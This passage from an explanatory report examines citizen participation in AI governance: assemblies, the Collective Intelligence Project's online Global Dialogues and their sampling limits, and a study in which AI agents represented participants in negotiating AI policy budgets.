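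Three of the People's Panel's seven recommendations were to give citizens a continuing role in governing AI. Connected by Data campaigns for the same thing and is now interim secretariat for the Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. But members of the government-run Belgian panel also wanted citizens to be more involved. People who give up several days for an assembly probably already like the idea of assemblies, and a good experience may strengthen that view. Support for more assemblies is therefore one of the results that generalise least reliably to the public.

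In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, Landemore (2026) proposes a global citizens' assembly independent of both AI companies and national governments. It would consider how fast the most advanced AI should develop, the kind of question Petit and Oleart found missing in Belgium. Someone would still have to pay for it, write the briefing and choose the first speakers.

### Global Dialogues

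Only a few dozen people can take part in a typical assembly. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that also advised on Meta's forum on AI agents, tries to include many more through its Global Dialogues. Participants answer questions online, write their own views and vote on what others have written. The ninth round, about the role AI should play in democracy, had 1,103 participants in 69 countries.

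About half of them (49.7%) most wanted an AI that helps them understand community issues while they make the decisions themselves. Only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them, and 8.4% chose a human who decides for them. Even when asked to assume that AI decides more accurately than people, 71% said it should never set a criminal sentence. This is consistent with the British juries, in which only eight of 36 jurors chose the most accurate system for criminal justice.

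The Collective Intelligence Project says the dialogue is not a nationally representative poll. It recruited participants through Prolific, and 67% were under 35. There were an average of 16 participants per country, too few to describe opinion in most individual countries, and weighting couldn't correct for the absence of people without reliable internet access. The same article still refers to what "the global public" wants. The sampling is most likely to have skewed the finding that people prefer AI to human help with community decisions, because people who do paid tasks online are probably more comfortable with AI than most.

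The dialogue is better evidence of which arguments appeal to different kinds of people. For each statement, the researchers can calculate the share of each demographic group that agrees and look at the lowest figure. One of the most widely accepted statements was that humans should make the decisions because they are the ones affected, with which at least 45% of every group agreed. Using the lowest figure keeps a small group's objections from being obscured in the overall share, but it exaggerates disagreement when groups are small. If ten groups of 50 people came from populations in which exactly half agreed, the lowest result would typically be about 39%.

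### Sending an AI representative

Another way to include more people is to let AI speak for them. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, tested this at Google DeepMind with 746 Americans from Prolific. The task was to divide a budget between four priorities on an AI safety topic. On privacy, for instance, these included limits on government surveillance and personal ownership of data. Each person tried three methods in random order:

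- joining a discussion with four AI agents that played other people
- giving an interview to an AI agent, which then represented them in such a discussion
- giving an interview to a single AI, which wrote the budget by itself.

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. Average satisfaction was 7.6 out of 10 for joining the discussion, 6.9 for having a representative and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that representatives closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct participation. That figure comes from one of their three satisfaction measures, and the other two imply about 58% and 40%. Representatives did better on fairness, where their ratings weren't clearly different from those for direct participation.

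Because software played everyone else in the discussion, these results are evidence of how people feel about the three methods, not of what the public wants done about AI. They also don't show whether people would rather send an agent than join a real assembly. Participants split evenly when asked to compare having an agent with a discussion among humans, but they hadn't tried such a discussion in the study.

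A separate experiment suggests that AI representatives would not give everyone an equal voice. In 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, the final budget came closer to a person's wishes if their agent was told to write longer messages, cooperate less or state its demands in numbers. Agents also had more influence if they spoke later or were based on one of Anthropic's Claude models. People who knew how to instruct an agent, or could afford a better one, could therefore get more of what they wanted.

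Anthis and colleagues first asked the simulated people to write policies in words. They were so easily satisfied that every discussion ended as early as it could, so the researchers switched to budgets, in which more money for one priority means less for another. Human assemblies could use the same method to uncover disagreement behind an agreed text. After approving their recommendations, members could each privately divide 100 points among them, and the organisers could publish the full spread of answers.
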